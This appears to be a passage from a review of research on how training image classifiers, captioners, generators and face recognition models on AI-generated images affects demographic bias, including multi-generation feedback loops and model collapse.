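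All these scores are low. After training on photographs, OpenCLIP scored 6.3% overall on this test set, whereas the original CLIP ranked the right caption in its top five for about half of the same collection's images. CLIP was tested on finding captions for images, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. Scores this low leave little room for a gap between them to show.

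### Faces: bunching and the default person

Chen and colleagues measured self-similarity and person preference on FairFace, a collection of face photographs with demographic labels. The models represented images of women as more alike than images of men, and this difference fell from 0.42 to 0.20 on a normalised scale when generated images replaced all the training photographs. The spread between age groups also fell, from 2.0 to 0.6. The researchers describe both as steady reductions in bias, although the gender difference rose to 1.34 when 20% of the training images were generated.

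Replacing photographs with generated images changed person preference a great deal for every group. After training on photographs, the model preferred "a photo of a person" to the gendered text for about 65% of men's faces and 66% of women's. After training on generated images alone, it did so for 100% of both, and scores at the maximum can't show a gap. When the alternative text named an ethnicity, the preference fell from 51% to 18% for white faces and from 48% to 11% for Black faces. The model then preferred the text naming an ethnicity for most faces, though it still chose "a photo of a person" more often for white faces. Chen and colleagues see no clear trend in these results. Because all groups moved together, the cause is probably where each model places the phrase "a photo of a person" among its texts, so the scores are weak evidence of how it treats particular people.

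### Captions: skin tone in one model and not the other

| Generated images in training | ClipCap: skin-tone leakage | ClipCap: gender leakage | ClipCap: wrong gender | Transformer: skin-tone leakage | Transformer: gender leakage | Transformer: wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.0% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 11.0% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.7% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 12.1% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 5.1 | 4.8% | 0.6 | 6.1 | 14.6% |
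| 60% | 1.6 | 3.9 | 4.5% | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10.7% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.6% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 11.1% |
| 100% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.1% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.2% |

Both captioning models amplified the skews in the human captions even when trained only on photographs, since every leakage score in the first row is above zero. Only ClipCap's skin-tone leakage increased fairly steadily as generated images replaced photographs, from 1.1 to 3.1. In COCO, white and Black people tend to appear in different settings, and Chen and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion exaggerates this. If so, the Transformer should have learned the exaggeration from the same images, but its skin-tone leakage was 2.2 in both the first and last rows. The images therefore can't be the whole explanation, and ClipCap's dependence on CLIP may matter.

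The size of the increase is also doubtful. Much of it came when the share of generated images rose from 80% to 100%, and caption quality dropped sharply at the same step. ClipCap's CIDEr score, which measures how closely captions match human ones, fell from 105.0 to 102.4 over the first four steps and then to 84.6. Leakage scores are also noisy. In Garcia and colleagues' tests on CC3M images, ClipCap's skin-tone score had a standard deviation of 6.5 points when they retrained the text classifier ten times. Chen and colleagues used different images and their results table gives no margins of error, but establishing a two-point change would require much less variable measurements.

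CLIPScore, a standard quality check that uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits its picture, would have missed the problem. ClipCap's score rose slightly as its skin-tone leakage grew. Chen and colleagues attribute this to both models using CLIP, Stable Diffusion to encode prompts and ClipCap to encode images.

### Were the photographs already skewed?

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a general increase in bias. One is that the photographs were already skewed, so replacing them with skewed generated images changed little. The CC3M validation set has 3,166 images of lighter-skinned people and 318 of darker-skinned people, and COCO's has 7,466 of men and 3,314 of women. Activities also differed by gender in the part of CC3M that Garcia and colleagues labelled, where workers marked 27% of the men and 5% of the women as doing sports, and 21% of the men and 43%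 of the women as posing.

The generator's skews plausibly resemble these, because both come from the web, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* traced much of Stable Diffusion's gender bias to web data of this kind.

Still, the generated images don't seem to have been as skewed as the photographs. Garcia and colleagues fed the CC3M validation captions to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of the version Chen and colleagues used, and labelled 100 of the resulting images by hand. Where the caption used neutral words such as "person", 47.4% of the images showed men and 35.5% women, and 54.0% showed lighter and 26.6% darker skin. In the photographs they had labelled, 63.6% of the people were men and 79.7% had lighter skin. The sample of generated images is small, and only some captions are neutral. But if these figures are roughly right, the swap should have helped darker-skinned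 people, and on CC3M it didn't. Existing skew could explain a gap that stays the same, but not an age gap that widens or a gender gap that closes.

If Chen and colleagues' results are mainly due to skew already present in web photographs, replacing those photographs with generated images should still make little difference as generators improve. Replacing a carefully balanced collection could do real harm, but the experiment didn't test this.

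### Did blurred faces hide gender and age?

The other explanation is a fault in the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often smeared faces in pictures of several people, and Chen and colleagues found many such faces in their training images. A network can't learn much about gender or age from a smeared face, so it may have learned less about both from the generated images.

Some of the results fit the blurring explanation. The gender gap in retrieval closed, and the differences in self-similarity between genders and between age groups shrank. In Garcia and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, about 17% of the images from neutral captions received neither gender label, compared with about 1% of the people in the photographs. But the widening age gap in retrieval doesn't fit, and the Transformer's gender errors varied between 10.7% and 14.6% without a trend. ClipCap made fewer gender errors as the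 share of generated images grew, which might mean that it recognised gender better or mentioned it less. Chen and colleagues illustrate the blurring with examples, but they didn't remove the blurred images and train again, so the explanation remains a guess.

If blurred faces from the 2022 generator kept the gender gap down, the improvement would probably disappear with current generators, which draw clear faces. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against treating such faults as features. Repeating the experiment with a recent generator and the same captions would test the two explanations. The results should stay roughly the same if existing skew explains them, but the gender gap should return if blurring does.

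The study covers one generator and a single round of replacement, so it can't show whether skew builds up over repeated rounds of training. The original CLIP trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs, more than 140 times as many as this study used, and effects that are lost in noise at 5% retrieval could be visible in a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also analysed gender, age, skin tone and ethnicity separately, which could hide poor results for groups defined by two of these traits. Checking would take far more labelled photographs, since Garcia and colleagues' 35,347 labelled people include only 823 Black women, compared with 13,651 white men.

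### Generated images as examples in a prompt

Newer evidence concerns a related use of generated images. Large vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested whether the gender of the people in the examples affects the answers.

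The gender of the people shown in a model's examples affects its gender bias when the answer involves gendered words. Bias here is measured as the error rate on images of men minus the error rate on images of women. In one test, the model MiniCPM saw a person at work and had to choose "his" or "her" for the owner of an object, such as a doctor's stethoscope. Without examples it scored −27.5 points, making far more errors on images of women. After eight examples that all showed women, it scored +27.2. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller in captioning, and absent in answering questions about a picture.

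Xiang and colleagues then replaced the photographs in the captioning examples with images that two 2024 generators, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, made from the same captions. Each caption stated the person's gender. Overall, bias fell, but most models also mentioned gender less often, writing "a person" where they had written "a man". Such captions count as correct, so a model could appear less biased just by leaving gender out.

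To separate the two effects, Xiang and colleagues recalculated the gap using only the captions that mentioned gender. The table gives the size of this gap in points, whichever gender it favoured, measured with eight examples in the prompt.

| Model | Gender in the examples | Photographs | FLUX images | Stable Diffusion 3.5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | Men only | 2.87 | 2.75 | 2.57 |
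| Phi-3.5 | Men only | 2.04 | 1.94 | 1.84 |
| MiniCPM | Men only | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL | Men only | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Idefics3 | Women only | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3.5 | Women only | 2.53 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| MiniCPM | Women only | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL | Women only | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Including the runs with four examples, the gap was smaller with generated images in 24 of 32 comparisons, larger in six and unchanged in two. So the drop in bias isn't only a result of saying less, but it is small. The test set has 1,065 images of each gender, so a tenth of a percentage point is about one image. Most of the bias that one-sided examples introduced remained after generated images replaced the photographs.

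Counting only captions that mention gender doesn't fully separate the effects either, because which captions those are depends on the models' output. For example, a model might make all its gender errors on pictures where the person has their back to the camera. If generated examples make it write "a person" for exactly those pictures, its error rate on the remaining captions falls, although it recognises gender no better than before. A fairer test would compare only the images for which the model mentions gender under both conditions. Testing the choice between "his" and "her" would also be fairer, because the model has to pick one and the gaps are large enough to measure, but Xiang and colleagues tried the generated images only in captioning.

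## Training over several generations of synthetic data

Chen and colleagues replaced photographs with generated images only once. On the web, the replacement can repeat, because people publish generated images, developers collect them along with photographs, and the next generator learns from the mixture. Any skew that one generator adds then enters the next one's training data. In June 2026, *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, still treated it as unsettled whether synthetic data hides bias or compounds it through such loops.

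### How small errors build up

A small error can become a large one when each generator trains on images from the previous one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose men are 60% of the people in a collection of photographs, and every generator raises the odds of drawing a man by a fifth compared with its training set. The first generator then draws 64% men, a change few people would notice. The table shows what happens if each later generator trains only on its predecessor's images, and what happens if half of every training set is real photographs.

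| Generator | Men, no real photographs after the first round | Men, half real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 64% | 64% |
| 5th | 79% | 68% |
| 10th | 90% | 68% |

Repeated training can also degrade the images themselves, a process known as *model collapse*. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) traces it to two sources of error. A generator may be too simple to represent its training data exactly, and every training set is a finite sample that can miss rare cases by chance. If one image in 1,000 shows a certain group, a random set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none, and the next generator can't learn to draw a group that is missing from its training set. Rare cases therefore disappear first. Late in the process, the different kinds of image blend into something close to an average.

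### When the skew stays bounded

When half of each training set is real photographs, the invented skew levels off because they pull the set back towards 60%. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) proves a similar limit for models that label images. In its setup, people label m new photographs each round, the current model labels k more, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. All the photographs are real, so only the labels can be wrong.

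Their condition concerns how closely a model's output matches its training data. A training method is *uniformly faithful* with error δ if, on average, the skew in a model's predictions differs from the skew in its training data by at most δ, whatever labels that data carries. The newest model's skew then differs from the skew in the human labels by at most

δ × (m + k) ÷ m,

however many rounds follow. To see why, let q = k ÷ (m + k) be the share of new labels that come from models. The first model adds an error of up to δ. At most qδ of this reaches the next model through the training data, and that model adds up to δ of its own. The total is at most δ + qδ + q²δ + …, which sums to δ ÷ (1 − q), the same as the formula above. If the error is 2 points, the skew can grow by at most 4 points when models supply half of the new labels, and by at most 10 when they supply 80%. If people supply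 none, the formula sets no limit.

Adding a model's outputs to its training data keeps the proportions of labels stable when the outputs behave like samples from that data. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with photographs of female health workers that give no clue whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the women are nurses. A classifier that always picks the likelier label calls every new woman a nurse, and if its labeled photographs double the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two thirds of the new women as nurses keeps the share at 67%, but its labels are right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing "nurse".

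Most classifiers pick the more likely label, but some behave like samplers, predicting labels in roughly the proportions found in their training data. One conjecture is that networks that fit their training data perfectly, including unusual cases, tend to do this where they are uncertain. Experiments support the conjecture, but Taori and Hashimoto's two image experiments suggest that it holds only for some tasks.

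In one experiment, half of the small pictures in the dataset showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions grew by 0.3 points when models supplied half of the new labels and by 0.8 points when they supplied 80%. The other experiment used photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In activities that lean female, 70% of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90% of them female. Given this initial 20-point error, the formula permits any skew up to 100%. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female was 95% when models supplied half of the new labels and 97% when they supplied 80%. Labels for activities that lean male also became more male. The first model accounted for most of the amplification, and the feedback loop added five to seven points.

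Image generators sample by design, so they should come closer to the condition than classifiers do. Zhang and colleagues studied generators that take no prompt and found that large diffusion models shifted the shares of attributes less than small ones did, even though their image quality scores were similar. Picking the version of a generator with the best quality score did not guarantee the smallest shift. Classifier-free guidance works against the condition because it is designed to favour typical images. In the invented example of engineers, guidance raised the share of men from 75% to 90%, an error of 15 points in one round. The theorem covers labels on unchanging photographs, so it applies to generated images only by analogy, though the same sum limits a group's share of a generator's output.

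### Chains of classifiers and generators

Wyllie and colleagues ran loops of up to 40 rounds, most of which used no real data after the start. They call a change in the available data caused by earlier models *model-induced distribution shift*. This can happen when a classifier's predictions become labels for the next one, when a generator's images become training data for the next one, or when people whom a model serves badly stop using it, so that later data contains fewer of them.

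Two of the four datasets consist of handwritten digits and house numbers in red or green. The colour stands in for a demographic group, and the classifier has to tell low digits from high ones. The other two datasets show faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier predicts whether annotators called a person "attractive", and the groups are men and women. On FairFace, it predicts gender, and the groups are seven races and two age bands. The researchers stopped the face experiments after five to ten generations because of their cost and carbon footprint.

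They used two fairness measures that run from 0 (equal) to 1. The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between groups in how often they receive the favourable label. The *equalised odds difference* is the larger of the gaps between groups in the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without a label who receive it.

In the simpler setting, one generator supplies the images for every classifier in the chain. A model trained on real data labels the images for the first classifier, and each classifier labels the images for the next. In the other setting, the generators also form a chain, each trained on images from the one before it.

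| Dataset | Classifiers in sequence | Generators and classifiers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured handwritten digits | Accuracy fell 10–15% over 40 generations, and both fairness gaps grew | Images lost all use for training by generation 15 |
| Coloured house numbers | Accuracy fell 10–15%, and both fairness gaps grew by about 0.2 | Lost all use by generation 5 |
| CelebA faces | Accuracy was close to chance from the start | Lost all use within one to five generations, and men vanished from the images |
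| FairFace faces | Accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, and the equalised odds gap grew by 0.2 | Lost all use within one to five generations |

The loop explains only a small part of the accuracy lost on faces. A classifier trained on FairFace's photographs recognised gender with 88% accuracy, while the first classifier trained on generated faces reached 57%, when guessing gives 50%. Replacing photographs with generated faces lowered accuracy by about 31 points in one step, so the loop could lower it by only about seven more before it fell to the level of guessing. The generators were variational autoencoders, an older type of model whose images tend to be blurry, so these results are weak evidence of how fast a loop would damage a classifier if the faces came from a current diffusion model.

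Men make up 42% of the CelebA photographs but fell to 0% of the generated faces. Wyllie and colleagues called men the "minoritised" group because they saw that the images were converging on women. The experiment shows that a training loop can erase a large group, but it is not evidence that loops single out groups that already suffer discrimination.

It is hard to predict which group will survive. The handwritten digits drifted towards something like an 8, so high digits came to dominate while both colours remained common. The celebrity faces drifted towards "unattractive", although slightly more than half of the photographs were labelled "attractive". The FairFace images deteriorated badly but kept their overall balance of genders and groups.

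Labelling errors make the results for race less reliable. The attribute classifier that assigned race was right on 62% of real faces. It was by far the most accurate on white faces, and its accuracy differed by 43 percentage points between the best and worst groups. Wyllie and colleagues report that white faces dominated the FairFace training batches, but some of that dominance may come from the classifier's poor accuracy on other groups.

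They also tested whether it matters which model labels the images as they degrade. On both digit datasets, classifiers trained on their predecessors' labels ended up 10 to 20 points more accurate than those trained on the original annotating model's labels, because the predecessors' labels adapted to the changing images. But they were also much less fair, by about 0.6 on the handwritten digits. The classifiers trained on the original model's labels eventually gave everyone the favourable label, which closed the fairness gap completely but made them useless.

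A developer who checked each classifier against its predecessor's labels would have noticed none of this, because accuracy measured that way was nearly 100% and fairness was nearly perfect.

On the handwritten digits, Wyllie and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the generators' training batches from 0% to 90%, with real images making up the rest. Accuracy generally fell further and the group gaps widened more as the synthetic share rose. The classifiers lost some accuracy even at 0%, because each one still passed its mistakes on as labels.

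### Corrective sampling

Wyllie and colleagues also tried to use the loop for *algorithmic reparation*, a term from earlier work that proposes using models to redress past discrimination. To choose the training images for each batch, the program draws about a quarter more images than it needs (a third more for images of house numbers), labels them by group and class, and fills an equal quota for each combination, such as "woman, attractive" and "man, attractive". If a combination has too few images, the program makes up the difference with random ones.

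When one generator supplied all the images, this sampling substantially reduced both fairness gaps on the digits and on CelebA. It did not make the FairFace classifiers fairer, because the generator produced too few convincing faces of most races. When the generators also formed a chain, choosing the generators' training images preserved group and label balance better than choosing the classifiers' images. Choosing the generators' images also led to fairer but somewhat less accurate classifiers on the handwritten digits and CelebA. On house numbers, however, it left wider fairness gaps than choosing the classifiers' images did.

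To fill the quota for a rare group, the program picks that group's few images repeatedly, so they go through more rounds of relabelling and copying than other images. Over many rounds, this could make the group's images worse even as their number rises. Wyllie and colleagues chose equal quotas for convenience and do not claim that meeting them would repair any real injustice.

### Loops that keep the original images

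Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, tested a milder training loop and got mixed results. They kept the original images throughout. In each round they retrained a generator on the current training set, added the new images it produced, and discarded generated images more than three rounds old. People rejected new images that looked obviously generated, and a program removed those scored lowest by CLIP and the previous round's classifier.

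The subgroups in this study are not demographic. In the coloured digits, they are colours. In CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, they are the five related categories that share each label. Hard ImageNet has no marked subgroups. The objects in each of its 15 categories tend to appear against the same kind of background, so the dataset tests whether a classifier relies on the background instead of the object.

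The study calculates *equality of opportunity* as one minus the average gap in true positive rate between subgroups. *Disparate impact* is one minus the average relative gap, so it depends on the ratio between two subgroups' rates. Higher values are fairer for both metrics. *Maximum disparity* is the largest gap between any two subgroups, and lower values are fairer. The researchers also tracked accuracy on the subgroups where each classifier did worst.

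| Experiment | Rounds | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colours spread evenly | 10 | Rose for most networks | All three measures improved slightly; the weakest subgroups gained in two large networks and lost in three small ones |
| Digits, colours spread unevenly | 10 | Rose | All three measures improved; the weakest subgroups lost in VGG-19 and gained in AlexNet |
| CIFAR, networks trained from scratch | 10 | Fell, by up to 20% for the smallest network | Equality of opportunity and maximum disparity improved for every network; disparate impact changed little, except in the smallest network, where it worsened |
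| CIFAR, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 10 | Fell faster | Equality of opportunity and disparate impact worsened for more networks |
| Hard ImageNet | 4 | Generally fell, but small networks gained at first and then levelled off | Every network relied less on backgrounds |

On CIFAR, the gaps between subgroups narrowed while the networks trained from scratch became less accurate, so part of the improvement may just come from lower accuracy on every subgroup. This would also explain the odd result for LeNet, the smallest network. For example, if accuracy on two subgroups falls from 60% and 50% to 30% and 22%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, which improves equality of opportunity. But the better subgroup's relative advantage grows from a fifth to more than a third, which worsens disparate impact.

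The CIFAR images were also poor. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, was above 200 in every round (lower is better). Losses this general may come from poor image quality and have little to do with which subgroups the images show.

On digits, the large network VGG-19 improved on its weakest subgroups when colours were spread evenly and got worse when they weren't. The small network AlexNet did the opposite. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They conclude that skew in the original digits did not significantly amplify bias over the rounds.

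To explain such varied results, they propose a formula for the bias B of the next round's classifier:

B(next) = (1 − γ) × (1 + δ_D + δ_Q × (1 − q) + δ_U × u) × B(now).

Here γ is the network's capacity to resist bias, δ_D reflects the biases already in the dataset, q is the quality of the generated images, and u is how far the generator over-represents common cases. The constants δ_Q and δ_U set how strongly quality and over-representation affect bias. Bias grows if the product in front of B(now) is above one and shrinks if it is below one. With γ = 0.1, a bracketed term of 1.05 would cut the bias by 43% in ten rounds, while a term of 1.2 would more than double it. Small differences between experiments could therefore determine whether bias grows or shrinks.

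Zhang and colleagues call this a conjecture and did not fit it to their data. Some results count against it. They name VGG-19 as a network with high capacity to resist bias, but on the unevenly coloured digits its weakest subgroups did worse while AlexNet's improved. The formula also implies that a classifier with no bias stays unbiased forever, whereas Wyllie and colleagues found that training loops can create unfairness from balanced data.

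### Chest X-rays that drifted towards men

The clearest evidence of demographic drift comes from medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), He, Xiang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model, without prompts, on 5,534 real chest X-rays. They trained each later generation only on 5,534 images produced by the one before. The share of men rose from 53% in the real images to 70% by the fourth generation, and the share of women fell from 47% to 31%. Ages ranged from 18 to 100 in the real images but became concentrated around 60. The images also became less similar to real X-rays with each generation, with Fréchet distances of 23, 51, 79 and 116.

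The reliability of these shares depends on the sex and age labels, which the researchers had to assign because a generated X-ray has no patient. They name the classifier that labelled diseases but not the one that labelled sex and age. If that classifier tended to label unclear X-rays as male, the share of men would appear to rise as the images blurred.

The study compared classifiers trained on 5,000 real or 5,000 synthetic images, testing both on 500 real X-rays. It reported diagnostic accuracy by disease but did not measure it by sex or age. The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Training on synthetic images instead of real ones lowered the AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real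 ones brought no consistent benefit.

He and colleagues infer from the drift that classifiers trained on fourth-generation images would do worse for women, young adults and the elderly. That is plausible but uncertain. The chest X-ray model that Alloula and colleagues tested did just as well on old patients even when its further training left them out, but its earlier training had included such patients. A classifier trained only on fourth-generation images might get hardly any images of old people.

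Adding real images to the training sets helped unevenly. When half the images in every set were real, men made up 52.6% of the fourth generation, almost exactly their original share, but the results for other proportions of real images varied. Real images did less to correct the drift in age, which He and colleagues measured as the average number of years by which ages would have to move to restore the original distribution. That drift was 10.3 years with no real images, 10.5 with a quarter, 8.6 with half and 7.6 with three quarters.

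Drift this large in a loop with 75% real data suggests that a single round causes much of it. By the reasoning behind Taori and Hashimoto's bound, such a loop can multiply a generator's one-round error by at most 1.33, so at least one generator must have shifted ages by about 5.7 years on its own. But an attribute classifier that guesses middle age for unclear images could produce the same pattern.

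In a smaller version of the experiment, generating more images did not reduce the share of men, who made up 74% of the fourth generation whether each training set held 500 images or grew to 2,500. Filtering out the worst quarter of the synthetic images improved image quality by 40% when a quarter of the data was real, but He and colleagues do not report how filtering affected the mix of sexes or ages.

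### Why the loops disagree

| Study | Real data in later rounds | Filtering | Rounds | Starting skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and Hashimoto (labels on images) | All original data, plus 20% or 50% of each new batch | None | 16 or 90 | 50% dogs; 70% women in activities that lean female |
| Wyllie and colleagues (digits, faces) | None in the main runs, half in some | None, but corrective sampling in some runs | 40 for digits, 5–10 for faces | 70% of one colour in each digit class; 58% women in CelebA; FairFace roughly balanced |
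| Zhang and colleagues (digits, objects) | All original images | By people and by programs | 10, or 4 for Hard ImageNet | Even or uneven colours; strong link between objects and backgrounds |
| He and colleagues (chest X-rays) | None in the main run; 25%, 50% or 75% in others | In one test | 4 | 53% men |

The amount of real data is the best-supported explanation for the differences, because Wyllie and colleagues and He and colleagues each changed it while holding the rest of the loop fixed. The loops without real data deteriorated badly. Of the two studies that always kept the original data, the one by Zhang and colleagues found no consistent trend in bias. In the other, by Taori and Hashimoto, the skews they tracked grew after the first model by less than a point for dogs and by five to seven points for women. It is unclear how much real data is enough, since in the X-rays half was enough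 for sex but three quarters was not enough for age.

More rounds of training did not reliably increase bias. Four rounds on purely synthetic X-rays produced a large drift, while ten rounds with the original digits kept in the training set left most fairness measures slightly better. The starting skew also mattered little, both in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues and in the handwritten-digit experiments by Wyllie and colleagues, which varied the balance of groups and classes. The X-rays drifted even though they started close to balance. Filtering may have helped Zhang and colleagues, but they used it throughout, so its contribution is unknown.

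The studies also differed in the quality of their generators and in how they produced the images. None of the experiments specified the desired mix of people in a prompt. A developer who names the gender in each prompt could reset the balance of men and women every round, but the images of each group could still become less varied.

In text models, gender bias can worsen before ordinary quality measures do, so those measures alone may miss early drift. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had generated. After one round, their index of the gender gap in true positive rates for recognising occupations had risen from 13.2 to 15.8, while accuracy on occupations and on a general knowledge test had barely changed.

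## Face recognition trained on synthetic faces

Face recognition is well suited to studying inherited skew because its standard tests use real photographs of several demographic groups. Researchers can train a model on synthetic faces and then measure how well it recognises real people in each group. They also have a practical reason to use synthetic faces, because most large collections of real ones came from the web without the consent of the people in them. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros et al., 2025) lists 16 real collections, ten of which their creators no longer distribute.

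### How face recognition works

A face recognition model has to cope with people it has never seen, so it can't just learn a list of names. Instead it turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and two pictures of one person should get similar embeddings. Engineers train it on many pictures of each of several thousand people, treating each person (an *identity*) as a label. Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, use a common formula for the probability that a picture shows person y:

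P(y) = exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) ÷ [exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + sum over all other people j of exp(s cos θ_j)].

Here θ_j is the angle between the picture's embedding and a reference direction for person j, m is 0.35 and s is 64. Training raises this probability for the right person. Subtracting m lowers the right person's score, so the network has to place each person's pictures well apart from everyone else's. After training, engineers discard the reference directions and keep the network that produces the embeddings.

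In a test, the model gets two photographs and decides that they show the same person if their embeddings are more similar than a chosen threshold. It can make a *false match*, treating two people as one, or a *false non-match*, treating one person as two. The usual test for racial differences is Racial Faces in the Wild, which has about 3,000 people and 6,000 pairs of photographs in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing scores 50%.

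### Making people who don't exist

Usually, one generator makes a seed face for each synthetic identity, and another makes more pictures of that face with different poses, lighting and expressions. If these pictures are too alike, the recognition model doesn't learn to recognize someone whose head is turned, but if they differ too much, they no longer look like the same person.

Both steps rely on real faces. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, most generators learned from real collections such as CASIA-WebFace, which has 494,414 images of 10,575 people, or FFHQ, which has 70,000 photographs from Flickr. The second step often uses a recognition model, also trained on real faces, to keep the identity constant. For example, the generator in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) trained on four million real photographs, with help from a recognition model trained on another real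 collection. DigiFace-1M, which Microsoft rendered with computer graphics, needed far fewer real faces because it started from scans of 511 people who had consented.

### Skews in the early synthetic sets

*Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) compared three synthetic face datasets with the real photographs used to train their generators, and labelled the faces with attribute classifiers.

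| Image set | Men | White faces | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 55.2% | 80.5% | 3.0% |
| SFace-60 (generator trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 60.5% or 66.5% | 80.2% | 3.4% |
| FFHQ (real) | 45.6% | 66.9% | 4.0% |
| USynthFace-400k (generator trained on FFHQ) | 48.6% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| Syn_10K_50 (generator trained on FFHQ) | 49.8% | 71.4% | 0.2% |

The figure for men in SFace-60 is uncertain because the published shares of men and women add up to 106%, but the generator increased the share of men either way. The shares of white faces stayed close to those in the real photographs or rose a little, while older people nearly disappeared from the two sets based on FFHQ. The age labels are rough because the age classifier put only about 60% of real test faces in the correct range out of eight. Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation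 Models*, found a larger shift in race: a diffusion model trained on faces that were 57% White and 43% Black produced faces that were 66% White.

Pictures of the same synthetic person also sometimes got different gender labels. In CASIA-WebFace, on average 95% of the pictures of one person got the same label. In Syn_10K_50, the average was only 71%, probably because its makers blended pairs of identities without checking that their genders matched.

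Huber and colleagues then tested one recognition model trained on each synthetic set and one trained on CASIA-WebFace. The table gives their accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild. The error ratio is the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 85.5% | 84.3% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 3.15 | 2.10 |
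| SFace-60 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 3.94 | 2.01 |
| Syn_10K_50 | 59.8% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 66.0% | 3.76 | 1.34 |
| USynthFace-400k | 60.3% | 67.7% | 72.4% | 69.1% | 4.45 | 1.44 |

All three synthetic sets widened the standard deviation across groups but lowered the error ratio. The ratio fell because error rates rose for every group, so it isn't evidence of greater fairness. The model trained on real photographs had error rates of 15.7% for Asian faces and 7.5% for Caucasian ones, a ratio of 2.1. With Syn_10K_50, the rates were 40.3% for African faces and 30.0% for Caucasian ones, a ratio of 1.3.

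On another test, Balanced Faces in the Wild, the standard deviation also fell for two of the three synthetic sets, from 2.92 to 2.41 and 2.33. Huber and colleagues suggest that inconsistent ethnicity across images of the same identity may reduce bias. But those two models also lost about 15 points of accuracy, which could by itself have narrowed the differences. The gap between men and women widened for all three, from 1.9 points to between 2.6 and 3.0.

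Synthetic sets have become much better since then, but the gaps between demographic groups haven't shrunk as much. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* presents VFace10K, a set of 500,000 images of 10,000 synthetic people. A model trained on it averaged 93.9% on five standard tests, close to the 94.8% of a model trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs. The researchers then measured how many same-person pairs each model recognised in eight groups, with the threshold set to allow false matches in 10% of different-person pairs overall. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, the rates ranged from 65.0% to 77.5% for the model trained on VFace10K and from 89.5% to 94.6% for the one trained on real photographs. The gap between the best and worst groups was about 12.6 points for the synthetic set and 5.1 for the real one.

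### A set balanced by prompt

None of those synthetic sets contained equal numbers of each group. Atzori and colleagues found that 8,290 of the 10,000 identities in DCFace, a widely used synthetic set, looked Caucasian and only 252 looked African. Balancing is easy with a text-to-image model because the user can name the group in the prompt.

In *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux to generate demographically balanced sets of seed faces. They combined seven age ranges, four races (White, Black, East Asian and Latino Hispanic) and two genders into 56 descriptions and generated 200 faces for each, or 11,200 per generator. The prompts also varied hairstyle, glasses, lighting, background and camera at random, independently of the group, and both generators got the same prompts.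 The variations of these seed faces came from Arc2Face, which builds pictures from a face embedding, and four versions of IP-Adapter, which steers Stable Diffusion with a reference image.

The researchers trained the same type of network on each set and kept each set to about 10,000 to 11,000 identities. The number of images per identity varied, which is the main weakness of the comparison. The researchers chose one threshold for the whole of Racial Faces in the Wild and applied it to every group.

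| Training set | Images per identity | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace (real) | 22 | 81.8% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 3.03 |
| DCFace | 54 | 73.3% | 79.4% | 86.2% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 4.67 |
| DCFace, reduced | 20 | 69.1% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 79.1% | 77.2% | 5.16 |
| Balanced SD3.5, IP-Adapter variations | 33 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 1.06 |
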